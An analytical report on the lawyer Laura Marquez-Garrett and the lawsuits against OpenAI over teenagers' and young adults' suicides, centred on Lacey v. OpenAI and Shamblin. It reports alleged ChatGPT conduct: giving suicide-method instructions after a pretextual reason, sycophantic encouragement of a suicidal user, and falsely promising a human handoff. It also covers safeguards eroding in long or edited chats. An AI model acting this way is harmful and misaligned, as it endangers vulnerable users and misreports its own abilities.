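# The lawyer in Wired's March 2026 profile and the lawsuits against OpenAI over teenagers' suicides

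## The Wired profile, the lawyer and the law behind the suits

Laura Marquez-Garrett is an American lawyer who represents families suing technology companies over harm to children and young adults. Since November 2025 she has also represented families suing OpenAI. They allege that answers from its chatbot, ChatGPT, helped cause their relatives' suicides.

On March 19, 2026, Wired published a profile of Marquez-Garrett, "The Fight to Hold AI Companies Accountable for Children's Deaths." The lawyer's own firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, summarized it in a notice posted on May 7, *Laura Marquez-Garrett Featured in WIRED* (2026). The notice says the profile covers Marquez-Garrett's work to hold technology companies accountable, and it highlights the suits against OpenAI. One client is Cedric Lacey, whose 17-year-old son Amaurie died by suicide. Lacey's suit is one of seven that Marquez-Garrett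 and the firm's founder, Matthew Bergman, filed against OpenAI in the fall of 2025. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT is a product, not merely a neutral platform, and that its developer can therefore be liable for a defective design. By the firm's count, the two lawyers have contributed to more than 1,500 of the 3,000-odd suits brought over five years against Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap and other companies for alleged harm to children.

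### A specialist in electronic evidence

Marquez-Garrett graduated from Harvard Law School in 2002 and spent the next twenty years at large commercial firms, mostly defending companies, according to their biography at the Social Media Victims Law Center. At the last of these firms, Lane Powell, Marquez-Garrett founded and led the electronic discovery group, according to Aspen Ideas' *Laura Marquez-Garrett*. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other. Electronic discovery, Marquez-Garrett's specialty for about a decade, involves finding digital records such as emails, phone data and server files, keeping them unaltered and satisfying a court that they are genuine.

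The specialty suits the ChatGPT cases well because their central evidence is the chat log, the stored messages between the user and the chatbot. In a car crash case, experts infer from the wreckage what the car did. In these cases, the user's account may still contain the product's exact output, if the family can get into it.

Marquez-Garrett joined the law center in January 2022, according to the center, or in February, according to Mass Torts Made Perfect, a conference for plaintiffs' lawyers. Marquez-Garrett has since filed more than 1,200 complaints, the documents that open lawsuits and set out what the plaintiffs allege.

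### The law center and Tech Justice Law

Bergman, too, once worked for defendants. As a young associate at a large Seattle firm, he represented companies charged with environmental violations, according to Lewis & Clark Law School, where he studied. He then spent about thirty years suing asbestos companies. He founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021, the year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified to Congress about the company's internal research on young users. The center's *Matthew Bergman Recognized in The Trial Lawyer Magazine for Pioneering Social Media* (2026) describes the parallel he saw with asbestos: a popular product, a documented link to serious harm, and a maker that knew of the risk and kept quiet. His strategy was to sue social media companies over the design of their services rather than what users posted. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found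 against Meta and YouTube in a case of that kind.

Bergman's firm says it represents nearly 2,000 families, while his old law school says it has more than 2,500 clients. During the Los Angeles trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl removed Bergman from the committee that steers the plaintiffs' side after he gave a BBC interview inside the courthouse, where recording is banned (Rubino, 2026). She also fined him $1,100, according to Mehta's *When the Social Media Lawyer’s Own Selfie Backfired*. He remained the plaintiff's lawyer, and the episode does not affect the merits of the OpenAI suits.

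The center's partner in those suits is Tech Justice Law, until recently the Tech Justice Law Project, which the human rights lawyer Meetali Jain founded in 2023. It does strategic litigation, choosing cases for their chance of changing the law. It is much smaller than the center, and *Meet Our Team* lists a staff of seven, including a former Justice Department analyst and a former software engineer. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), Jain estimates that about 250 people have contacted the organization since May 2024 about harm they attribute to chatbots, and that roughly 80% of them are men. These people sought out a lawyer, so the figures don't measure how common such harm is among users. OpenAI told the Bureau that the situations were "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognize distress and guide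 people toward real-world support.

### Who pays for the suits

Few bereaved families could pay a litigation firm by the hour for several years. The Social Media Victims Law Center instead works for a contingency fee, taking a share of any money the case brings in and charging nothing if there is none. Its page for families considering a suit, *Free ChatGPT Suicide Case Evaluation*, promises these terms without naming a percentage, which is normal for the trade. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, examined the websites of 500 injury lawyers and found that only 4.4% gave any information about the usual fee. The going rate is about 33%, so a $3 million settlement would bring the lawyers about $1 million. According to a 1993 estimate, contingency fees finance around 96% of American personal injury litigation.

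The lawyer also advances the client's expenses, which can run to five or six figures, and usually absorbs them if the case is lost. Some firms use outside money to cover that risk. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Litigation Funder* (2026) reports that the law center has had an arrangement with a litigation funder, Flashlight Capital, since June 2024. The article concerns the social media cases and does not mention the suits against OpenAI.

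Business groups say that this way of paying lawyers rewards volume. The American Tort Reform Association argues in *Alarming Expansion in Public Nuisance Litigation Revealed by ATRA Report* that lawyers and investors who quickly gather thousands of claims can push a company into a global settlement even where the science is weak. The US Chamber of Commerce's legal arm, the Institute for Legal Reform, goes further in *Plaintiffs’ Firms Manufacture Lawsuits and Seek to Control Media* and accuses the plaintiffs' bar of producing mass litigation on an assembly line. Both groups speak for the kind of company that gets sued, but Engstrom and Venook (2023), in *Harnessing Common Benefit Fees to Promote MDL Integrity*, also accept that large grouped proceedings in the federal courts attract claims with nothing behind them, such as those from people who never took the drug in question.

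Engstrom and Holland-Stergar stress that most injury suits are genuine. In a 2005 survey, only 3% of federal trial judges called groundless litigation a large or very large problem. Lawyers who earn nothing from a losing case have good reason to turn it away. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite a recent study in which lawyers rejected 53% of the injured people who approached them, compared with 22% in the late 1980s. Even harsh critics of the contingency fee concede that without it many injured people would never reach a court.

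The volume criticism probably applies less to ChatGPT than to drugs or medical devices. There are dozens of cases, not thousands, and a chat log shows whether the person used the product and what it produced. A log cannot establish whether the conversation caused the death, so some cases could still be weak on causation. Another objection may fit better: critics say contingency fees steer cases toward money and away from changes in the product, because a lawyer who is paid a third of the money recovered earns nothing from a new safety feature.

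### How a chatbot produces a reply

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that engineers have fitted to text. According to the University of Central Florida, the model works by next-token prediction, calculating the most probable next word or word fragment from the user's message, adding it, and repeating until the reply is complete. The model's input also includes the earlier turns of the conversation, so a long exchange in one mood shapes the replies that follow.

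Two stages of training set the probabilities. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. OpenAI then adjusts the model toward the answers it wants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the main steps. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then gives the model prompts, scores the responses against "reward signals," and changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

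That last signal can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The best-documented case involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which the plaintiffs in the first group of lawsuits call defective. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update whose training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update because trial users liked it. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called the launch the wrong decision.

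A plaintiff can use OpenAI's written admissions that its checks had missed a behavior with possible consequences for mental health, and that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while." But the faulty update was live for less than a week, and OpenAI then restored the earlier version, which it described as more balanced. A family whose relative used GPT-4o for months therefore has to show that the ordinary version was defective too.

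ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, later updated) describes how it developed. The company began testing memory in February 2024 and opened it to free users that September. At first it stored a list of saved facts, such as a preference for meeting notes in bullet points. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and in June free users got a lighter version that drew on recent ones. Users can switch memory off, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless a user asked it to.

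In a suicide case, memory could support either side's argument. It might deepen a lonely user's attachment to a program that seems to know them, or it might supply the context needed for a safer reply. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, brought it back after some paying users objected, and later announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The lawsuits continue, since they concern what the model did while people were using it.

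### From complaint to trial

A civil case in California begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and has it delivered to the defendant. The defendant can answer it or first file a demurrer, a motion arguing that the complaint fails in law. The judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so a ruling against OpenAI would not be a finding that ChatGPT caused a death. If OpenAI wins, the plaintiff often gets a chance to rewrite the complaint.

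Next comes discovery, usually the longest and most expensive stage. Each side can demand documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. The families can ask for OpenAI's test results and internal messages, and the company can ask for medical records and the rest of the dead person's digital records. Either side may then argue that the evidence is too one-sided to need a trial. If neither succeeds, a jury decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not. In many cases the parties settle first, as Character.AI, a rival chatbot company, did with the families suing it. California can also assign similar suits from different counties to a single judge. The ChatGPT cases are coordinated this way in San Francisco as JCCP 5431, which covered 33 lawsuits by December 2026.

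Lawsuits over a death usually include two kinds of claim. A wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives and covers their own loss when another party legally caused the death. A survival action is a claim the dead person could have brought, which the estate or a successor carries on, and it covers the harm the person suffered while alive.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. It applies only to products, which is why the lawyers insist that ChatGPT is one. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design rather than a fault in one copy. California juries may find a design defect if a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Failure to warn is the claim that a maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about.

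A negligence claim, by contrast, requires the plaintiff to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Negligence per se makes this easier, because violating a safety statute can itself count as evidence of negligence. It also helps explain why the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) listed assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter among the allegations when it announced the first suits. A private plaintiff cannot prosecute these crimes, but can cite a criminal statute in a civil case as the standard that the defendant allegedly violated.

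The plaintiff must prove causation under each of these theories. OpenAI also has a possible defense in Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. That law is hard to apply to a chatbot because the company's own model writes the replies.

### The main cases by date

Tech Justice Law Project published the complaints of November 2025, and the 2026 dates below are those of announcements by Tech Justice Law.

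- **October 2024:** Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The case ends in a settlement in 2026.
- **August 2025:** The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine bring the first suit against OpenAI over a suicide.
- **November 6, 2025:** The law center and its partner file seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager: Shamblin, Irwin, Fox, Enneking, Madden, Brooks and Lacey. Some concern suicides, and others concern people who survived delusions that they blame on ChatGPT.
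- **June 11, 2026:** In the Carrier case, a mother sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.
- **July 1, 2026:** Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, sues OpenAI.
- **October 16, 2026:** Tech Justice Law announces several more suits against OpenAI, including the Habib case. One of the suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

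## Lacey v. OpenAI: the death of Amaurie Lacey and the claims made over it

Cedric Lacey sued three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive, in San Francisco on November 6, 2025 (case CGC-25-630808). He is suing as a father and as his son's successor in interest, the person who takes over the legal claims Amaurie had when he died. Of the seven suits filed that day, his is the only one about a minor. The account of Amaurie's chats is an allegation by the family's lawyers, not a court's finding.

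### From schoolwork to the last chat

Amaurie was 17 and lived in Calhoun, Georgia. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, he started using ChatGPT for everyday questions and schoolwork, and later began to confide in it about his deepening depression and thoughts of suicide. The lawyers quote one reply assuring him that he was not "broken or hopeless" and offering "someone in your corner." They object that the reply did not steer him toward family or friends and that the conversation went on. Tech Justice Law, the father's other legal team, has a public page on the case, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, which describes an intense attachment that grew over weeks while Amaurie withdrew from other people and activities.

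On June 1, 2025, Amaurie opened four chats. In the last, which began at 4:18 p.m., he asked about a method of suicide. ChatGPT held back at first. Amaurie then gave a harmless reason for asking, and ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and gave him the instructions. When he asked a related question, ChatGPT again answered in detail and asked whether he had a specific situation in mind. He then brought up the method again, this time without the harmless reason. The lawyers allege that even then the system did not raise an alert or notify a person, and that Amaurie used the information that night. Tech Justice Law gives the date of his death as June 2.

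The lawyers mention no crisis line or other referral in this chat. The only protective response they describe is the first hesitation, which ended once Amaurie gave a single explanation. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to quote, and OpenAI may point to other passages.

There may not be many other passages, because Amaurie had deleted most of his conversations. His family, searching for an explanation, found the last one among the few that remained, under the title "Joking and Support," which ChatGPT had generated. A single afternoon's chat can show what ChatGPT told him about suicide, but much of the case against the design is about weeks of growing dependence, which would need more evidence than that chat.

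OpenAI may still hold some of the missing material. It normally erases deleted chats from its servers within 30 days, but in May 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered it to keep them, and it had to do so until late September. Anything Amaurie deleted in his last weeks falls within that period. His father's lawyers can request it in discovery, though they can't know in advance which side it will help.

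The lawyers have also described Amaurie's condition in ways that don't quite fit together. Their November 14, 2025 petition to coordinate the California cases lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms to Amaurie, in the same words it uses for the other plaintiffs. The petition appears with the judge's later order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Nothing in the account of his chats suggests delusions. Depression fits better, but whether ChatGPT caused it depends partly on the timing. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "caused addiction, depression," according to *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025), while the law center says he confided a depression that was already getting worse. OpenAI's lawyers will want to know when it began, and his medical and school records may be the best evidence.

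### What Lacey says is wrong with ChatGPT

The petition alleges the same faulty design in every case. It lists five features of GPT-4o that allegedly made users dependent: a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner that conveyed empathy, flattery that mirrored and affirmed the user's emotions, a push toward longer exchanges, and availability at any hour. The law center says earlier versions of ChatGPT lacked these features.

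Some of this will be harder to prove for Amaurie than for others. How much ChatGPT retained from his earlier conversations depends on what kind of account he had. The free service did not begin to draw on past conversations until the month he died, so if he used it, ChatGPT probably had little more than a short list of saved facts about him.

The plaintiffs can use OpenAI's own words to support the claim about flattery. Tech Justice Law's later complaint, *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), quotes the company's admission that GPT-4o was "overly supportive but disingenuous." But OpenAI wrote that about the April 2025 update, which it had withdrawn about a month before Amaurie's last chat. The claim that the chatbot pushed him to keep talking has better support in his own log, where the second answer about suicide ended with an offer of further help.

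The law center also alleges that OpenAI had the technical means to detect a dangerous conversation, interrupt it, direct the user to a crisis service and flag the messages for human review, but chose not to activate them. In Amaurie's case, this alleged failure probably matters more than the flattery, because ChatGPT's warm manner may explain why he confided in it but not why it answered his questions on June 1.

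### The week of safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The law center alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch before Google's Gemini. It also says that OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted the process was "squeezed" and that top safety researchers resigned in protest. Lacey's complaint, in a passage that Ortutay quotes, calls Amaurie's death the foreseeable consequence of OpenAI's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing."

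Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025) and *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025), two complaints by survivors, make the same charge in shared wording. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) also alleges that Altman overruled the safety team. This matters to his personal liability because in California, running a company does not by itself make an executive liable for its wrongs. A plaintiff has to show that Altman took part in the decision.

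The core of the allegation appeared in the press before the lawyers made it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fitted its preparedness tests of GPT-4o into one week. The company replied that it had not cut corners, though it said the launch had been stressful for its teams. The resignations are more mixed evidence. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, left the week of the launch and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left at about the same time but did not make that complaint.

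Connecting that week to Amaurie's death is harder. The preparedness tests covered catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Another two months of them might have revealed nothing about how the model would treat a depressed teenager. Nearly thirteen months and a series of updates also separate the launch from his death. Lacey could use that gap to argue that OpenAI had a whole year to run the tests it had skipped and still left the model as it was. That seems to me a stronger case for carelessness than the launch week alone.

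### Design defect and failure to warn

Lacey's first two claims are for strict product liability. Both assume that ChatGPT is a product, which is a separate dispute.

Lacey may have difficulty using the consumer expectations test, one of California's two tests for a design defect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's supreme court limited that test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI will probably argue that a language model is too complicated for that. Lacey can reply that nobody needs an expert to know how a homework helper should treat a 17-year-old who asks about suicide.

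Lacey has a better chance under the risk-benefit test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. In the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, expects courts to balance an alleged defect against the effect of a potential fix. Lacey should therefore probably propose a narrow fix. Removing memory or the friendly tone would change ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people. Ending a conversation once a user has asked about a suicide method would be much less disruptive, although it would sometimes cut off a novelist or a nurse.

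Feldman also asks whether AI models are more like libraries or like active advisers. The design claim is most vulnerable on this question, because if ChatGPT merely passed on information that Amaurie could have found elsewhere, OpenAI can argue that its design made no difference. Lacey needs to persuade the jury that ChatGPT was an adviser that his son had come to trust, but most of the chats that might show this were deleted.

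To prove failure to warn, Cedric Lacey must show that ChatGPT carried a substantial danger that OpenAI knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time. He must also show that ordinary users would not have recognized the danger, and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in the death. The petition alleges that OpenAI warned neither users nor the parents of minors about known hazards. The claim is weakest on whether a warning would have made a difference. A notice about emotional dependence might well have meant nothing to a depressed teenager, though it might have meant more to his father. The claim could therefore depend on Cedric Lacey's testimony about what he knew of the chatbot and what he would have done if warned.

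### The two negligence claims

For negligent design, Lacey has to prove that OpenAI owed Amaurie a duty of care, that a reasonably careful developer would have designed or tested GPT-4o differently, and that OpenAI's failure to do so was a substantial factor in his death. The shortened tests and the unused safeguards matter most to this claim. If OpenAI already had a tool that could interrupt such a chat, it will have trouble arguing that using it was too burdensome.

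The suit may be weakest on whether OpenAI had a legal duty to Amaurie Lacey. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counseled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not professional therapists, had no legal duty to refer him to one. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot owes a suicidal user no more than a pastor does. But the pastors were accused of failing to help, while Lacey alleges that ChatGPT supplied the instructions. Manufacturers also owe their users a duty of care that pastors do not owe their congregations. *Nally* therefore probably hurts the argument that OpenAI should have summoned help more than the argument that ChatGPT should have refused to answer.

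The claim of negligent failure to warn depends on what a reasonable company would have told its users, given what it knew or should have known. Lacey can cite OpenAI's admissions about sycophancy, but the company published them only about a month before Amaurie died. To prove that OpenAI knew about the problem earlier and didn't warn users, he will need internal documents.

### Penal Code section 401(a)

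Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Lacey relies on the statute to argue negligence per se. Under the state's Evidence Code, a jury must presume the defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was someone the law was meant to protect. OpenAI can rebut the presumption. Lacey has little trouble meeting the last two conditions, since the statute is meant to prevent deaths like Amaurie's. It is harder for him to show that OpenAI broke the law, because the statute covers only deliberate acts.

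Somebody has to have acted deliberately, and it is not obvious who. Criminal law does not treat software as having a state of mind. OpenAI can commit a crime, because the Penal Code counts a corporation as a person, but a corporation's intent has to come from the people who act for it. Nobody at OpenAI is alleged to have known about Amaurie. The lawyers stress that no human learned of his last chat, which is strong evidence that a safeguard was missing but makes it harder to prove that anyone acted deliberately.

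The plaintiffs respond that OpenAI acted deliberately when it designed ChatGPT. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a corporate law firm, the parents in Shamblin, one of the sister cases, allege that OpenAI deliberately aided suicide by designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users instead of refusing, to validate their thinking, and to show a false message about a handoff to a human. Applied to Lacey, the argument would be that OpenAI decided in advance how ChatGPT would treat suicidal users, including Amaurie. But a company can choose a dangerous design without wanting anyone to die. That may be reckless, but a court could easily hold that it is not deliberate aid.

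An older California case supports the same conclusion. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son died by suicide while listening to Osbourne's music. The appeals court rejected the claim and read section 401 as requiring intent and some direct participation in the suicide. Lacey's case is closer to direct participation because ChatGPT replied to his own questions a few hours before his death, whereas Osbourne sang to the general public. The intent requirement is still an obstacle to the claim against OpenAI.

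The Lacey suit also faces a free speech problem, though it may be smaller than the one other plaintiffs face. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's supreme court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, which the court understood to cover instructions given to a particular person. The decision doesn't bind California judges, but if they followed it, a case about instructions would be stronger than one about encouragement.

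Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The parties could dispute whether the law applies to a death in 2025. Even if it does, it would not establish the deliberate act that section 401(a) requires.

According to the petition, four of the November suits rely on section 401(a), but only Shamblin also cites the manslaughter statute, which Tech Justice Law describes as support for negligence per se. This gives Shamblin a fallback that Lacey lacks. Involuntary manslaughter requires serious carelessness but no intent to kill, so it fits a software company more naturally than section 401(a) does.

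The lawyers' later complaints suggest they may have doubted this theory. Tech Justice Law lists no negligence per se claim in Carrier, which also concerns a death. In Lines, whose plaintiff survived, it lists a negligence claim based on California's business code instead. If the section 401(a) claim failed, Lacey would lose a useful presumption and the support of a criminal statute, but his ordinary negligence claims would survive.

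### Unfair competition and the claims over the death

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The claim concerns the sale and promotion of a chatbot that OpenAI had allegedly tested too little and built to create dependence. It is weakest on the requirement that a private plaintiff have lost money or property because of the practice. A subscription fee would qualify. If Amaurie had a free account, his father will have to show another financial loss, because the law does not treat a death as one. The statute doesn't provide for damages, so it is mainly useful to his father because it allows a court to order OpenAI to change its practices.

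For the wrongful death claim, Cedric Lacey has to prove that a wrongful act caused his son's death and that the death harmed him. That harm can include the loss of his son's company and support, but not his grief as such. The claim has no separate theory of fault, so it depends on the product and negligence claims. Its strongest fact is that Amaurie allegedly used ChatGPT's answers within hours of receiving them. Its weakest point is that he carried out the act that killed him, and OpenAI has already disputed causation and alleged misuse of ChatGPT in the Raine case.

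For the survival action, Lacey has to show that Amaurie had a valid claim of his own when he died, and the lawyers cite the boy's growing dependence and isolation. Since 2022, California has allowed families to recover damages for the dead person's pain and suffering in such actions if they file within a set period, and Lacey filed in time. But he must prove that ChatGPT caused suffering distinct from the depression itself, and the missing chats could matter even more for this than for the wrongful death claim.

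Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a family, would also normally come through the survival action. Juries have awarded them in product cases where a company knew of a danger and failed to warn, or intentionally sold a defectively designed product, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which is a higher standard than applies to the rest of the case. The allegation that OpenAI knowingly cut its tests short is the obvious basis for such an award, if internal records support it.

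### The relief sought and OpenAI's response

Lacey is asking for money and for an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to change its conduct. Since he sued, OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so an order about that model alone would now do little for users. Lacey would have to show that the newer models share its faults, or seek an order covering features ChatGPT still has, such as memory.

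OpenAI has said little in public about Amaurie. When the seven suits were filed, it expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing them to understand the details, Ortutay reported. In that statement, which covered all seven cases, the company neither accepted nor disputed the account of his last chat.

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026, and paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over. His order, published by the Superior Court of California, also barred proceedings on challenges to the complaints during the pause, so OpenAI could not yet ask a judge to decide whether section 401(a) applies to a chatbot.

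## Shamblin and Enneking: how chat logs are used as evidence

Amaurie Lacey deleted most of his chats, but Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M, left thousands of messages. His parents sued OpenAI in Los Angeles on the day Cedric Lacey sued in San Francisco, and they attached a 69-page transcript of their son's entire last conversation to their *Amended Complaint* (2026). Anyone can check the lawyers' account against it, which is unusual this early in a case. Karen Enneking sued on the same day as Shamblin's parents, over the death of her son Joshua, but her lawyers' public account quotes only short excerpts from his chats.

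### Zane Shamblin's last conversation

Zane opened the chat at 11:36 p.m. on July 24, 2025, in his car beside a lake in Texas. ChatGPT titled it "Casual conversation." He was drinking, had already written a long goodbye note, and had with him the means to end his life. He mentioned the note at 12:03 a.m. ChatGPT continued to reply in slang, with questions and games about the stories he had written and how people would remember him. It sent its last reply at 4:11 a.m.

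ChatGPT offered crisis help only at the end, when it told Zane at 4:08 a.m. that it was letting a trained human take over. It sent that message five times in under two minutes, and one included the 988 crisis line's number. By the lawyers' count, that was the only mention of the line all night. No human joined the chat. When Zane sent his farewell again, ChatGPT replied with its own.

He had reason to ignore ChatGPT's promise to bring in a human. According to the *Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT had sent him the same message about three weeks earlier. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically.

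### From replies to defects

The parents' lawyers allege three design defects. They say OpenAI gave the model conflicting instructions that kept it from recognizing suicide planning. They also say OpenAI didn't make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide, though it allegedly did so for requests involving copyrighted material, and that it built in features that made users dependent. The lawyers don't match every ChatGPT reply to a defect, but it is fairly clear why they include the main replies.

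| Time | What happened in the chat | What it is meant to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 12:04 a.m. | ChatGPT called the goodbye note a "mission statement." | Sycophancy, even in a crisis |
| About 2 a.m. | Zane asked why he was stalling, and ChatGPT told him he wasn't. | Failure to notice doubt and act on it |
| 3:21 a.m. | ChatGPT said it loved him and asked if he was ready or wanted to "coast" a little longer. | Humanlike affection and a push to keep talking |
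| 4:08 a.m. | ChatGPT promised a human who never came. | A false safeguard, which also supports failure to warn |
| 4:11 a.m. | ChatGPT said goodbye. | No automatic end to the conversation |

One passage from a chat log can support several claims. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) gives an unusual example from the unfair competition claim, in which the parents allege that ChatGPT's open-ended questions and clinical empathy amounted to practicing psychotherapy without a license.

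The lawyers use the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behavior, to connect the replies to decisions at the company. They allege that until May 2024 OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The new rules told it to stay in such conversations without encouraging self-harm, and a revision in February 2025 took suicide off the list of banned topics. ChatGPT did stay in the conversation with Zane, but much of what it wrote broke the rule against encouragement, so OpenAI can answer that its rules were sound and the model failed to follow them. That defense is more useful against a negligence claim than against a strict liability claim.

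The conversation's length is also part of the argument. The *Amended Complaint* cites an OpenAI document from August 2025 as a sign that the company had tested GPT-4o on self-harm with single prompts, where it scored 100% on refusing instructions. OpenAI has since admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But length alone can't explain why the safeguards failed in Zane's conversation, because ChatGPT told him only 35 minutes in that it wouldn't try to "drag you back into the light," and it sent the crisis messages after more than four and a half hours.

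Zane's older chats show how ChatGPT's replies to him changed. In November 2023 he asked ChatGPT how it was going, and it answered that it was just a computer program without feelings. By late 2024 it was greeting him like an old friend. The lawyers blame GPT-4o, but they also quote chatty, lower-case replies from January 2024, more than three months before that model came out. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was just matching Zane's style. But in those January replies ChatGPT also encouraged him to see a therapist, which gives the lawyers a good answer.

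### Checking the complaint against the transcript

The transcript is damaging, but the lawyers' account goes beyond it in several places. They write that Zane told ChatGPT about his note and preparations, and that it responded by offering to "post up right here for a bit." ChatGPT wrote those words at 11:40 p.m., more than twenty minutes before he mentioned the note. They also write that he brought up his brother's graduation to talk himself out of suicide, and that ChatGPT dismissed it as a reason to stop. In the transcript he mentions in passing that he will miss the ceremony, and ChatGPT replies that this "ain't failure. it's just timing." That is a terrible reply, but the exchange doesn't show why Zane brought up the graduation.

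An accurate quotation can also mislead. The lawyers quote a 12:07 a.m. reply in which ChatGPT praises a morbid joke, but they leave out a later line from the same reply, "you don't gotta walk offstage just 'cause the curtains feel heavy." OpenAI would want a jury to see that line, and the parents would then read out the words that follow it, "but whatever you choose."

Summaries leave out even more of the chat logs. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the chatbot as repeatedly asking whether it was time yet. The questions quoted in the complaint gave Zane a choice between going ahead and talking longer. Describing them that way is fairer but hardly better for OpenAI, since neither option was to get help.

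The omission most useful to OpenAI concerns another chatbot, since OpenAI can ask what that chatbot told Zane. The lawyers quote his remark that he had spent more of the past month with AI than with people. They leave out his next sentence there, in which he said he had been on "one chat site" from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. His later messages suggest that the site wasn't ChatGPT. Elsewhere the lawyers mention that he used other AI products, but they also allege that ChatGPT was the only confidant he communicated with in his last month.

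Some of the standard wording in the *Amended Complaint* does not fit Zane. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for suicide, but their account of his chats quotes only encouragement. At one point they class him among "minor users," probably a leftover from a case about a teenager. They spend pages on psychosis, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* includes his case. Yet Zane remarked twice that night that ChatGPT's replies were machine predictions, so he doesn't seem to have been deluded about what he was talking to. His remarks also make it harder to argue that a warning about the nature of the product would have changed his behavior, though he might still have heeded a warning about dependence.

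These discrepancies could weaken the parents' case, because if an exhibit attached to a complaint contradicts its allegations, a California judge ruling on a demurrer follows the exhibit.

### The repeated messages

The transcript of Zane's final messages contains seven versions of nearly the same farewell between 3:59 and 4:11 a.m. The lawyers count eight because they include an earlier message with different wording. They treat the repetition as a sign that he was still undecided.

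He may instead have been editing his messages. ChatGPT lets users change a message they have sent and get a new answer, and Zane seems to have done this all night. At 3:34, for example, he asked about a song and ChatGPT guessed the wrong band. A minute later the same question appears with the band's name added. When a user edits a message, the old version and its answer normally drop out of the text the model works from. If that happened here, the text the model used to write the last farewell did not include the five earlier crisis messages.

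OpenAI could then argue that Zane reworded his message until the warning stopped. The parents could argue that a safeguard shouldn't fail because a suicidal man changes a few words, and that each new version gave OpenAI another chance to end the chat. The electronic file can probably show whether he was editing, which the printed transcript can't.

### Joshua Enneking and the promise of human review

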